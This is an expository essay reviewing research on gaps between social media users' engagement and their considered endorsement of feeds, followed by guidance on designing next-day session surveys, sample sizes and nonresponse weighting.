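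These users spent longer on the ranked feed and did not dislike what it showed them. But they valued its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they valued its political tweets less.

The political tweets the algorithm chose were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones. Across all topics, its choices were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 standard deviations each), and participants felt worse about the other side after reading them. The researchers think this may be why participants did not want more of the political tweets it chose. Participants felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the algorithm's tweets, but also slightly happier. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less anger, reasoning that a platform that tests its algorithms for retention would end up with one that makes people feel good.

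The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall, and each set of tweets came from a single moment. The results were similar when the researchers counted only the first five tweets of each feed, and when they used a language model's labels for the content instead of the participants' own.

### Choosing post by post

The researchers used the same answers to build a hypothetical feed for each person. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then kept the person's ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Compared with the ten tweets the algorithm chose, these contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

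The selection was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own party. Attacks on the opposing party were about as common as before. A Democrat who says no to an angry Republican tweet and yes to an angry Democratic one gets a calmer feed, but the remaining anger is all directed at Republicans. Readers did not feel significantly different about either party after these tweets than after the algorithm's.

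Part of this may come from the small pool of twenty tweets. The algorithm had picked about half of them for predicted engagement, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Many tweets also tied, because users had only three possible answers. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, hostile content fell greatly and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. A platform can therefore follow users' ratings and still have considerable freedom over what to show.

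*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that people favour their own group more in snap decisions than in slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from snap decisions will favour the user's group more than the user would want. In a laboratory test, 981 people chose four films from recommendations by strangers whose names suggested a race and a gender. Some had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. Hurried people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and unhurried people were 1.4 points more likely. A second test with 753 white men found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly lower for those in a hurry. The evidence that haste changes people's own choices therefore comes mainly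 from the first test.

They then looked at Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over video calls and rated friends' posts from "can skip" (1) to "definitely want to see" (7). These were again immediate ratings. Facebook tended to rank posts higher when users wanted them more. But among posts that users wanted equally, it ranked those from friends of the user's own race higher. Posts from same-race friends in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts from other friends in the next quarter up. The researchers found the same pattern in India between Hindus and Muslims. Milli and colleagues infer that ranking by stated preference would show people fewer posts from their own group, but in Milli and colleagues' own data it showed users relatively more posts from their own party.

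The two findings are compatible if people regard racial and political favouritism differently. Someone may be embarrassed to find that he skips his Black friends' posts, and correct for it when he rates them, but see nothing wrong with skipping posts by a party he opposes. Or he may hide a racial preference from the interviewer, although when Agan and colleagues asked 50 participants what they thought the study was about, none mentioned race. In either case, asking people what they want removes only the biases they are unwilling to stand by.

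*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them, which gave a small measure of engagement. Each then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants engaged no more with reliable sources than with unreliable ones, but gave reliable ones significantly more coins. The coins measure a preference about feeds in general, which participants stated a few minutes after using the mock feed very briefly, so they fall somewhere between an immediate rating and endorsement.

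In a later interview, the participants chose one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a feed for that person out of 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than random orderings did. But they mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as evenly as the popularity ranking did, which did not happen when Twitter users chose for themselves. The researchers had balanced the 15 posts, which made an even mixture easier. The participants were also choosing for someone else. One of them disliked posts that told her she was wrong, but included some for an invented person who wanted to hear both sides. The feeds are therefore better evidence of what people think a good feed should contain than of what they would be glad to receive.

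The study also cannot show how common gaps are. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap, and the researchers did not interview the remaining four. But they counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news and then gave that category no more than one of the ten coins, so looking at a conspiracy post out of curiosity and liking it would be enough engagement to qualify.

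### Enjoying an article and being better off for it

Even immediate ratings can differ depending on the question. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers trained a separate model to predict each answer. They then asked 6,488 new participants how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles, and the system recommended one of the remaining ten to each person. Depending on random assignment, this was the article they were predicted, from their responses, to most actually want, the one they were predicted to most ideally want, or a random one.

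Participants could accept or decline the recommendation, but all of them then read the recommended article, so that the ratings would not come only from people who had chosen it. The main results compare the two kinds of recommendation among the 2,504 people for whom they differed:

| Measure | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
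| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The first row is engagement, and the others are ratings people gave within minutes of finishing the article. A researcher who asked only about enjoyment would have concluded that clicks serve readers well, while one who asked the same people whether their time on the same articles was well spent would have concluded the opposite. Delaying the question until the next morning is therefore only part of measuring endorsement, because the wording can reverse the result even in immediate ratings.

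The design makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for having the largest differences between actual and ideal preferences. The ideal recommendation was more often an article of personal finance tips, while the actual one was more often a story about a paternity scandal. Some participants may have called the finance article worthwhile because that is the respectable answer, and this survey bias would produce the same figures. Participants also only predicted whether they would return, since no one had a chance to use the service again. The researchers' prediction failed on one measure, as participants were no more likely to want similar articles in future after an actual recommendation than after an ideal one.

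In the initial ratings, however, for participants whose two recommendations would have differed, switching from the actual to the ideal article lowered the "actually want" score by only 4 points out of 100 and raised the "ideally want" score by 15. Many of these readers apparently had another article that they wanted almost as much and thought considerably better of.

### Posts that conflict with a user's values

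*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what people say they care about in general. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a standard inventory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and dominance. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. They then correlated these results with each participant's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

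Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm favoured among those posts conflicted slightly with theirs (−0.15). The conflict was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. The algorithm favoured posts that expressed the values of security, tradition and conformity to rules, and held back posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

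To find out where this came from, the researchers recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values at between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties, but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). The researchers propose a feedback loop in which users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm treats the replies as strong interest, and it then shows them more such posts. X's 2023 algorithm weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so even rare replies could have a large effect.

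The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, and if that share applies to the labelled actions, the estimate for replies rests on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has given it some support. In a post that 404 Media quotes in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that angry replies had caused people to see more such content. He also claimed that giving more weight to replies to friends' posts had since cut it by an order of magnitude, but the article includes no independent confirmation of that figure.

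A more basic difficulty is that nobody judged any of the posts, so the values inventory is neither an immediate rating nor endorsement. Someone who cares about tolerance may be glad to have read an intolerant speech by his senator, because he wants to know about it before voting. In the correlation, that post would still count against the feed. Conversely, a user may share every value in a post and still find it dull.

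Participants' impressions of the feed also differed from what the researchers measured. The values they thought the algorithm favoured correlated positively with their own in both parties, at 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. A survey that asks users whether their feed suits their values may therefore overstate how well the posts match them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ran experiments with 141 and 250 people and reports that when participants could set the weights of the values themselves, the feeds they designed diverged substantially from their engagement-based ones.

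### Plans, limits and a month away

Economists have mostly studied this question without ratings, by looking at whether people choose differently in advance than in the moment, or pay to change their own behaviour. People make advance choices away from the temptation, but these choices are not endorsement because they come before the experience.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied four months of records from an online DVD rental service whose customers received films by post and returned each one when they had finished with it. Customers kept documentaries and other films they felt they should watch for longer than entertaining ones such as action films. Those who ordered a worthy film before an entertaining one were also slightly more likely to return the two in reverse order. The study compared only behaviour, so the result cannot be due to people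 giving respectable answers to a survey. But customers may still be glad to have a film at home while it waits for a free evening. The difference also shrank as customers gained experience with the service, so some of it may have come from poor forecasting that they learned to correct.

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran an experiment with about 2,000 Android users. They offered some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use of particular apps. Setting limits was optional, but people who had the tool cut their use substantially. Other participants were paid to use their phones less, and continued to use them less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if phone use is habit-forming. From these responses, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

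That figure estimates how much less people would use social media without a self-control problem, not the share of their time on it that they regret. The researchers did not ask people to judge individual sessions. They modelled a person who plans one amount of use and then exceeds it, and fitted the model to the experiment. The calculation treats the plan as correct and the excess as a mistake. Anyone who accepts Bernheim and Rangel's rule would first want evidence that the person misunderstood something when he went over his limit. The limits are still strong evidence of a conflict, because people chose to set them and then had to live with the restriction.

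In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook altogether for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The main analysis covered 1,637 users. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher well-being and were less polarised, but were also less well informed about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and would have accepted less money to go without it again.

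None of these outcomes is endorsement in the strict sense, since someone may feel better for a month and still regret having missed the news. The lower price people asked for giving up Facebook is more informative, because they named it after experiencing life both with and without Facebook. Sobel's ice-cream test requires experience of both options, which few survey respondents have. The lower price suggests that regular users overestimate how much they would miss Facebook. But a month away may also weaken the habit, and people with a weaker habit need less compensation whether or not they have learned anything. The abstract does not report that the price fell to zero, and many people evidently still thought Facebook worth having.

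### Staying because others stay

Even a perfectly disciplined person can use a product that she wishes did not exist, so weak will does not explain all unendorsed use. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) makes this case with experiments on college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The economists asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. The average was roughly fifty dollars. The economists then asked how much students would value having most students at their university leave at the same time. A large share of users would have paid for this, even though they would have lost their own accounts too.

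An invented example shows how the two answers can be consistent. Suppose a month on TikTok is worth $30 to a student when her friends are on it. Being the only one without it is worth −$20, because she misses the jokes and the plans people make there. A month in which nobody has it is worth $40. If she leaves alone she loses $50, so she stays. If everybody leaves she gains $10, so she would pay up to $10 to have it shut down for everyone. Staying is not a lapse of self-control, and she would make the same decision on reflection as in the moment.

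A TikTok user may be glad that she used the app last night, given that her friends did, and still prefer that none of them had it. A survey could record her as satisfied or dissatisfied depending on the comparison in the question. Neither a time limit nor a better ranking of videos would help her much, because her difficulty is that her friends use the app. Researchers who find high use and low endorsement should therefore ask why people stay before concluding that the feed exploits an impulse.

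### Where the gap is large, small or absent

For single items, the average gap is modest even in studies designed to find one. If the groups were of equal size, the test statistics that Khambatta and colleagues report imply that recommending by ideal preference raised "time well spent" by roughly 0.20 standard deviations, raised "better off" by 0.37 and lowered enjoyment by 0.26. The drop for political tweets on Twitter was similar, at 0.18. Many people had no gap at all. If about two thirds of the participants were in the two groups being compared, the two models would have picked the same article for about four in ten of them, even though the researchers had chosen the set of articles to produce disagreement.

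The gap between behaviour and endorsement is clearer for politics than for most other subjects, and hostile posts may account for much of that. The gap also depends on the type of action. On X, following, liking and reposting agreed fairly well with people's values, but replying did not. How quickly people decide probably matters too. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues detected no favouring of the user's own group in friend suggestions, and people reported taking more care when choosing new friends than when choosing posts in the feed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because participants rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not whether they wanted the suggestion.

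People's judgements of a whole product can differ more from their behaviour than their ratings of individual tweets do. Some daily users of an app limited their use when they could, some valued Facebook less after a month without it, and some would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. These results are measured in minutes and dollars, so they can't be compared exactly with ratings of tweets, and some concern other people's use as much as the user's own.

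Users in these larger studies were not asked about an evening's use, which falls between a single post and a whole product. The student's complaint was about an evening's use, and the small regret studies remain nearly the only evidence on such complaints.

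## Designing a survey that asks outside the moment of use

A survey about whole evenings would help fill that gap. Its designer has to decide what users should judge, how long to wait before asking, where to ask, how to word the questions, whether to ask for a rating or a choice, and how to remind them of what they saw.

### What the user judges

Facebook's best-known survey is about single posts. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how the company began asking users whether a post was worth their time, and used the answers to rank links and later photos and videos. Meta, which owns Facebook, still mentions the survey on its page about feed ranking.

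YouTube's survey asks users to rate a single video from one to five stars and then to explain a low or high rating, according to the company's *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021). YouTube counts only the time spent watching videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

Companies can easily act on these answers, for instance by moving a poorly rated video down the ranking. But every video the student rated highly would count as valued watchtime, despite her complaint about the evening as a whole. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at Google who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says in AI Podcast's *YouTube Algorithm Basics* that he once ended up watching *Under Siege 2* on television late at night. The next day, he says, he would have wished he had gone to bed or read a book. His complaint is about how he spent the evening, so a better action film would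 not have helped.

A question about the session can capture that complaint. At a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on, one platform described session surveys as a useful middle ground between questions about items and questions about broad attitudes. However, a low session score does not show what went wrong.

Asking about individual features, rather than a whole app, can help show a company what to change. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 young Android users for a week with an app that recognised which part of YouTube, Instagram, Facebook or KakaoTalk (a Korean messaging app) they were using. After a session, the app listed these parts and asked which uses they regretted. Participants were more likely to regret using some features than others in the same app. They regretted checking the accounts they followed when nothing new was left, drifting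 from Instagram's search into the suggested posts beside it, and watching "just a bit more" of Facebook's recommended videos. A company could change any of the features involved without making it harder to send messages.

Questions about the whole product are better suited to a yearly check than to a test of one change. Two platforms at the workshop had used them in experiments, and participants agreed that most ranking changes moved the answers too little to detect. A large ranking change at Facebook in 2018 raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy" to guide everyday product decisions.

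The session is usually the best main unit for measuring endorsement, supplemented by a few questions about features. A session is long enough to include the downsides of staying too long and short enough for people to remember.

### How long to wait

Cho and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues used *experience sampling*, in which researchers prompt people during their daily lives to report what they are doing or have just done. People answer while their memories are fresh, and each person can answer many times. But someone who closes an app at midnight does not yet know how tired she will be in the morning. Cho and colleagues call what they measured "immediate regret", and it belongs with immediate ratings. Their end-of-week interviews, in which participants looked back over their accumulated use, come closer to measuring endorsement.

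Facebook's survey is harder to classify as immediate or delayed. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, writes that it "largely occurs outside the immediate reaction to a post", but does not say how long afterwards. If a user judges a post ten minutes later, while still scrolling, she has got past her first reaction, but her answer is still an immediate rating because she is still in the session she may come to regret.

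A survey sent the next day lets users consider later effects, such as lost sleep. Goodrow says that YouTube asks people the day after they watch a video whether they were satisfied with it, and uses the answers to predict which videos will get four or five stars "when we ask you tomorrow". Those answers count as endorsement, though only of single videos. The company did not mention a delay in its 2021 post, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its survey answers come from the next day. YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys on its help page among the signals behind its recommendations.

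A longer delay may also change what people regret. Ahmed and colleagues cite psychological research which found that in the short term people mostly regret things they did, but regret over things they failed to do builds up over time. Someone may regret an evening of watching videos the next day, but months later regret never having learned the guitar. Every group in an experiment therefore needs the same delay, or the effect of timing could be mistaken for a difference between feeds.

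After a break from the product, people can compare life with it and life without it. Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month, as described earlier. A survey could use the same kind of break, although their study asked for a price rather than a judgement of past use. After a month nobody remembers a particular session, so the survey has to ask about the product as a whole. A company could also survey people who return after some weeks away, but this would miss those who never return. The next day is the best default for a survey about a session, but a break is worth the expense when the question is whether people want the product at all.

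### Where to ask

Asking inside the app is cheap, and the company can match each answer to its logs. People also answer more readily there, as Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *Compass*. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users name what they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, Compass asks whether a video matches one of these preferences when the fit is unclear, suggests new preferences when they dislike something, and periodically summarises what they have been watching. It steers the feed by playing and liking suitable videos in the background, inserting some videos directly and removing others.

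In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that required them to open a separate page to change their preferences. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. One person in that group forgot that the extension existed. About half the videos Compass users watched matched something they had asked for, compared with a fifth in the other group. But matches were identified using a language model and a similarity score, and Compass was built to produce matches. Participants' own ratings of whether their time was well spent did not differ significantly between the groups.

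People writing in the feed also mostly asked for or rejected topics, such as football or video games, and rarely mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use. Barua and colleagues conclude that prompts in a feed lead people to reflect on whatever is on the screen. The student who stayed up until half past eleven might have told Compass that she wanted more cookery and fewer pranks, and still gone to bed too late. The answers Compass collects in the feed and those on the forms participants filled in after each session are immediate ratings. A list of preferences that someone revises away from the feed would be closer to endorsement, but Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements while watching.

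An email or text message can reach people the next morning, including those who have deleted the app. The link should open a page outside the product. If it opens the app, some people will start scrolling before they answer, and the survey will increase the use it is supposed to assess. Many people ignore such messages, so nonresponse needs separate treatment.

A panel consists of people who have agreed to answer repeatedly, often for money. Facebook has run its own panel. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) reports that more than a thousand people rated their experience every day, while a separate survey asked tens of thousands of users how much they had wanted to see particular stories. With an independent panel, outside researchers can also put the same question to users of competing products and keep asking people who have left one of them. But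 they need each member's permission to see any logs, and they have to pay participants. Ahmed and colleagues gave each participant a $60 gift card for the week, and Barua and colleagues paid $80. Regular questions may also change how panel members use the product. Several Compass users said they had become more mindful of what they watched, which makes them less typical of users in general.

### Which words to use

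Suppose a woman watches a report about a flood in her home town, followed by a compilation of pranks. A survey the next day could rank the two videos in several ways:

| Question | Flood report | Pranks | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was it worth your time?" | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| "Are you glad you saw it?" | Very, because she rang her aunt | A little | Flood report |
| "Do you regret watching it?" | No | Slightly, because it was late | Flood report |
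| "Do you want more like this?" | No, she knows enough now | Yes | Pranks |

"Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. Participants in the workshop found that it does not separate posts that were somewhat worth someone's time from those that were very much worth it, and that people rarely choose anything but the top two points of a five-point scale. YouTube once responded by offering the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". These options distinguish well between videos that people like, but they measure endorsement poorly because someone who was bored and someone who regrets watching must both choose "not good".

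"Glad you saw it" is the wording closest to the definition of endorsement, and "sorry you saw it" is its natural opposite. A question about regret covers only the negative half of the scale, since a person without regrets may be delighted or indifferent. But it prompts people to consider what they could have done instead, which a rating of pleasure may not.

"Want more like this" is about the future, so the answer depends partly on how much of something the person has already had. It also leaves "like this" undefined. The woman might want more pranks, more from the same comedian, or more short videos of any kind. According to Gupta, Facebook planned to avoid some of this ambiguity by asking whether people wanted more or fewer posts about a topic such as cooking, sports or politics. Meta's later interest survey and a measure called Retentive Relevance, which asks about returning for similar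 content, are also about the future. Companies use such answers mainly to train ranking models.

Labels for types of content are a poor substitute for any of these questions. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* reports that YouTube has begun asking viewers to rate videos as "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI. A viewer can agree that a video of a singing cat is slop and still be glad she saw it, so her rating doesn't show whether she valued the video.

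Companies sometimes choose a survey question's wording because the answers agree with scores they already use. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. For a survey of endorsement to be an independent check on the ranking, the designer should interview people about how they understand the questions and settle the wording before seeing which content it favours.

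### Rating or choosing

On a rating scale, one user's four may mean the same as another's five. Asking users to choose between two options avoids this problem. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes how the company showed people a viral post and another post and asked which they would rather see. If a significant number preferred the other post, the viral one could fall in the ranking.

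A choice between whole feeds takes longer to set up because people have to know both. A company could give each participant one version for a week and the other the next week, in random order, then ask which one they want to keep. This is close to Sobel's ice-cream test. Showing people two screenshots of ten posts side by side would be easier, but it would mostly test which feed makes the better first impression and couldn't show that one is harder to stop reading.

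A survey can also ask users to make a choice that takes effect. Ahmed and colleagues mention SwitchTube, an app that lets people watch YouTube either with its recommendations or in a "Focus Mode" that hides them. A log of how often people switch modes mid-session measures engagement. If the app asked them each Sunday which mode it should start in for the coming week, their answer would be much better evidence of endorsement.

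A choice between two feeds shows which one people prefer, but not whether they want either. Someone may pick the new version and still wish she used the app less. The options should therefore include "neither" and "no preference". At least one question should also use a rating scale from glad to sorry, so that the company notices if both versions are getting worse.

### Reminding people what they saw

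Few people can recall what they watched the day before. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the *day reconstruction method*, which helps people remember without using logs. They divide the previous day into episodes and note when each one began and ended. For each episode, they then report where they were, who they were with, what they were doing and how they felt. Working through the day in order helps them remember details, and it shows what came before and after the scrolling, such as dinner and a late bedtime.

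In its standard form, the method measures how people remember feeling during an episode, not whether they endorse having spent the time that way. A researcher can measure endorsement by adding the question "Are you glad you spent this time as you did?" for each episode. Since people also answer it for cooking, commuting and television, the researcher can check whether they are less glad of an hour on the app than of other hours in the same day.

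Recorded sessions allow more precise reminders, such as the screenshots and starting times that Guo and colleagues showed their participants. The participants chose which sessions to share, an important protection when screenshots may contain private messages, but the most embarrassing sessions may be missing as a result. Cho and colleagues reminded people of the features they had used, which is less intrusive but also less vivid.

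A reminder of the session can influence how people judge it as well as what they remember. Showing only the most-watched videos makes the session look better chosen than it was, and a large figure for minutes watched has the same problem as the chart of viewing hours discussed earlier. A fair reminder gives the start and end times in plain type, with about six thumbnails drawn at random from the session. Longer replays are a mistake because the person would then judge the videos partly on a second viewing.

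### When behaviour expresses endorsement

People also show what they want by choosing to limit or avoid a technology. *MyTime*, a study of a tool for limiting phone use, mentions people who gave up Twitter for Lent, deleted their Facebook accounts, or kept an old-fashioned phone to avoid owning a smartphone. Such decisions require giving something up, and most people make them when they aren't using the product.

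A self-set time limit is the easiest of these to measure. If a woman who averages 80 minutes a day on an app sets herself a limit of 30, she apparently does not want the other 50 to continue. A new user's limit is only a plan, like the advance choices that economists study. A limit set by someone who has used the app for months also reflects her judgement of those months, and it is even stronger evidence if she renews it after living with it. Pressing "ignore" when the limit interrupts a video is behaviour during use and should count as engagement.

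The measure has three weaknesses. The limit does not show whether she is glad of the 30 minutes she kept. It usually covers a whole app, so on Instagram it restricts messages to friends along with suggested posts, as Cho and colleagues complain. The absence of a limit also means very little, because few people use such settings. In Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray puts the share of people who use feed controls at 1% or 2%, and many of the others have probably never looked for the setting.

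Defaults matter as much as awareness. Cunningham and colleagues quote a Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes. Only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when it was on by default. Neither figure shows how many people want to see likes. A company that wants to use time limits as a measure should therefore require a random sample of users to choose either a limit or "no limit", with neither selected in advance.

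Backing out at the start of a session is weaker evidence. Ahmed and colleagues describe a six-week field experiment with 280 people, in which a tool called One Sec made participants wait briefly before an app opened and let them back out. Participants opened the apps 57% less often. Some must have realised they had no reason to open the app, but others may just have disliked waiting.

### How many answers a survey needs

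Suppose that half of an app's users say they are glad of yesterday's session, and the company wants to know whether a new ranking raises this to 52%. It assigns users at random to the old or the new version. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% *power*), the number of answers it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

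where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.52. This gives 7.84 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 answers per group. If one person in a hundred answers, the company has to send 980,000 prompts per group, or nearly two million in all. A panel in which everyone answers needs no extra prompts, but at $60 per person it would cost about $590,000 per group.

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 answers per group. If the 0.5% rise in satisfaction at Facebook was from 50% to 50.5%, detecting it would take about 157,000 per group. Small companies can't measure effects of that size, so their surveys are better used for large changes.

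Asking the same people several times helps less than it seems to, because one person's answers resemble each other. With five answers per person and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the company needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many answers as it would if each came from a different person, or about 21,600 per group from 4,300 people. This still saves money if recruiting people is the main expense.

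Asking people to choose between two feeds can require fewer answers. If every participant tries both versions and 52% prefer the new one, about 4,900 answers in total are enough to distinguish that result from an even split. But the company would learn only that slightly more people prefer the new feed, not whether more people are glad of how they spent their evenings.

### A sample questionnaire

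The questionnaire below is for a video app. The company emails it in the morning to a random sample of the previous day's users and asks each of them about one session. It begins, "Yesterday you used the app from 9.40 to 10.55 pm. Here are six videos from that session, picked at random." People who used the app in the past month but not on the previous day get a version of questions 2 and 3 about their last few weeks of use, followed by question 8.

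| Question | Answers | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How well do you remember this session? | Well; a little; not at all | People cannot judge what they have forgotten, so the company should report these answers separately |
| 2. Looking back, are you glad or sorry that you spent this time on the app? | Very glad; glad; neither; sorry; very sorry | This is the main measure of endorsement, and it comes before more detailed questions can influence the answer |
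| 3. Would you like to spend another evening this way? | Yes; yes, but for less time; no, I would rather do something else; no preference | It asks whether the user wants the use to continue, and separates too much of a good thing from the wrong thing |
| 4. What would you probably have done otherwise? | Slept; worked or studied; seen or called someone; watched something else; nothing in particular | Ahmed and colleagues found more regret at night and after people had been using productivity apps, when the alternative mattered more |
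| 5. Why did you open the app? | To find something; to contact someone; to pass the time; out of habit | A study that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that purpose or habit predicted how meaningful a session felt, while its length did not |
| 6. Are you glad or sorry about your use of each part: accounts you follow, recommended videos, search, messages? | Glad; neither; sorry; did not use it | As in the study by Cho and colleagues, it shows which part of the app to change |
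| 7. You have tried two versions of the feed, one last week and one the week before. Which would you keep? | Last week's; the earlier one; neither; no preference | Only people in an experiment with both versions get this question, which does not depend on how they use a rating scale |
| 8. Choose a daily limit for the app, starting tomorrow. | 15, 30, 60 or 90 minutes; no limit | The limit takes effect, so the answer has a cost, and no option is selected in advance |

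## How survey answers mislead, and what can be corrected

If the company emails this questionnaire to a million people and 1% of them reply, it will have ten thousand answers. Random error will be small, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and they may misremember the evening or pick the answer that sounds best. The company can correct some of these errors with arithmetic and prevent others with good design. A few have no known remedy, so it can only estimate how large they might be.

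### Who answers

LinkedIn has published unusually full figures on nonresponse. Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, describe a survey in its mobile app that about 0.6% of users answered. In the United States, 0.96% of members who were actively looking for a job answered, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the job seekers' score was 22.1 points higher. (The score is the percentage of people who rate their likelihood of recommending the product at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below.)

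The true average differs from the average among respondents by

(1 − r) × (μₙ − μᵣ)

where r is the response rate, μᵣ is the average answer of those who responded, and μₙ is the average that the others would have given. When r is 1%, the first factor is 0.99, so the error is almost the whole difference between the two kinds of people. Doubling the response rate only lowers that factor to 0.98. Reminders and prizes therefore help mainly when they bring in different people, and a prize that attracts more of the same people changes almost nothing.

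Nonresponse can bias a satisfaction score in either direction, and the direction is hard to guess. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large Google recommender whose users answered about 2% of surveys. They found that response rates rose with satisfaction. Duan and colleagues warn that after a redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond. A company can at least check whether respondents are unusual by comparing their usage logs with those of the people who didn't answer. If respondents use the app twice as much, the raw score mostly describes heavy users.

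### Weighting the answers

Suppose the company emails 100,000 heavy users and 100,000 light users. Heavy users answer more often but are less often glad of their evening:

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Response rate | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Answers | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| "Glad" answers | 1,200 (30%) | 800 (80%) | 2,000 (40%) |
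| People each answer stands for | 25 | 100 | |
| Estimated number of glad people | 30,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 (55%) |

The raw figure of 40% is too low because heavy users gave four fifths of the answers but are only half of the people asked. *Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each answer 1/p times, where p is that person's probability of answering. A heavy user's answer counts 1/0.04 = 25 times and a light user's 1/0.01 = 100 times, which raises the estimate to 55%. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so the 5,000 answers are only about as informative as 3,200 equally weighted ones.

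The 55% is right only if, within each group, users who are glad and users who are not are equally likely to answer. Suppose instead that glad users in both groups are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Then only 67% of light users and 18% of heavy users are glad, so the true figure is 42%. In that case, weighting moved the estimate away from the truth, because two errors in the raw figure had nearly cancelled out and the company removed only one of them. If users who are not glad are twice as likely to answer, the true figure is 68%. The answers don't show which case holds, so the company should publish the range from 42% to 68% along with the 55%.

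LinkedIn weighted its survey answers by job-seeking status and level of activity, which lowered its American score by 6.5 points and its German score by 10.9. It chose this pair from more than 20 attributes mainly because it changed the score most in almost every country, but a large change can be in the wrong direction. A more elaborate regression method gave similar results. That is only mildly reassuring, because the method used the same two attributes and one more. Duan and colleagues say they do not know how much bias is left.

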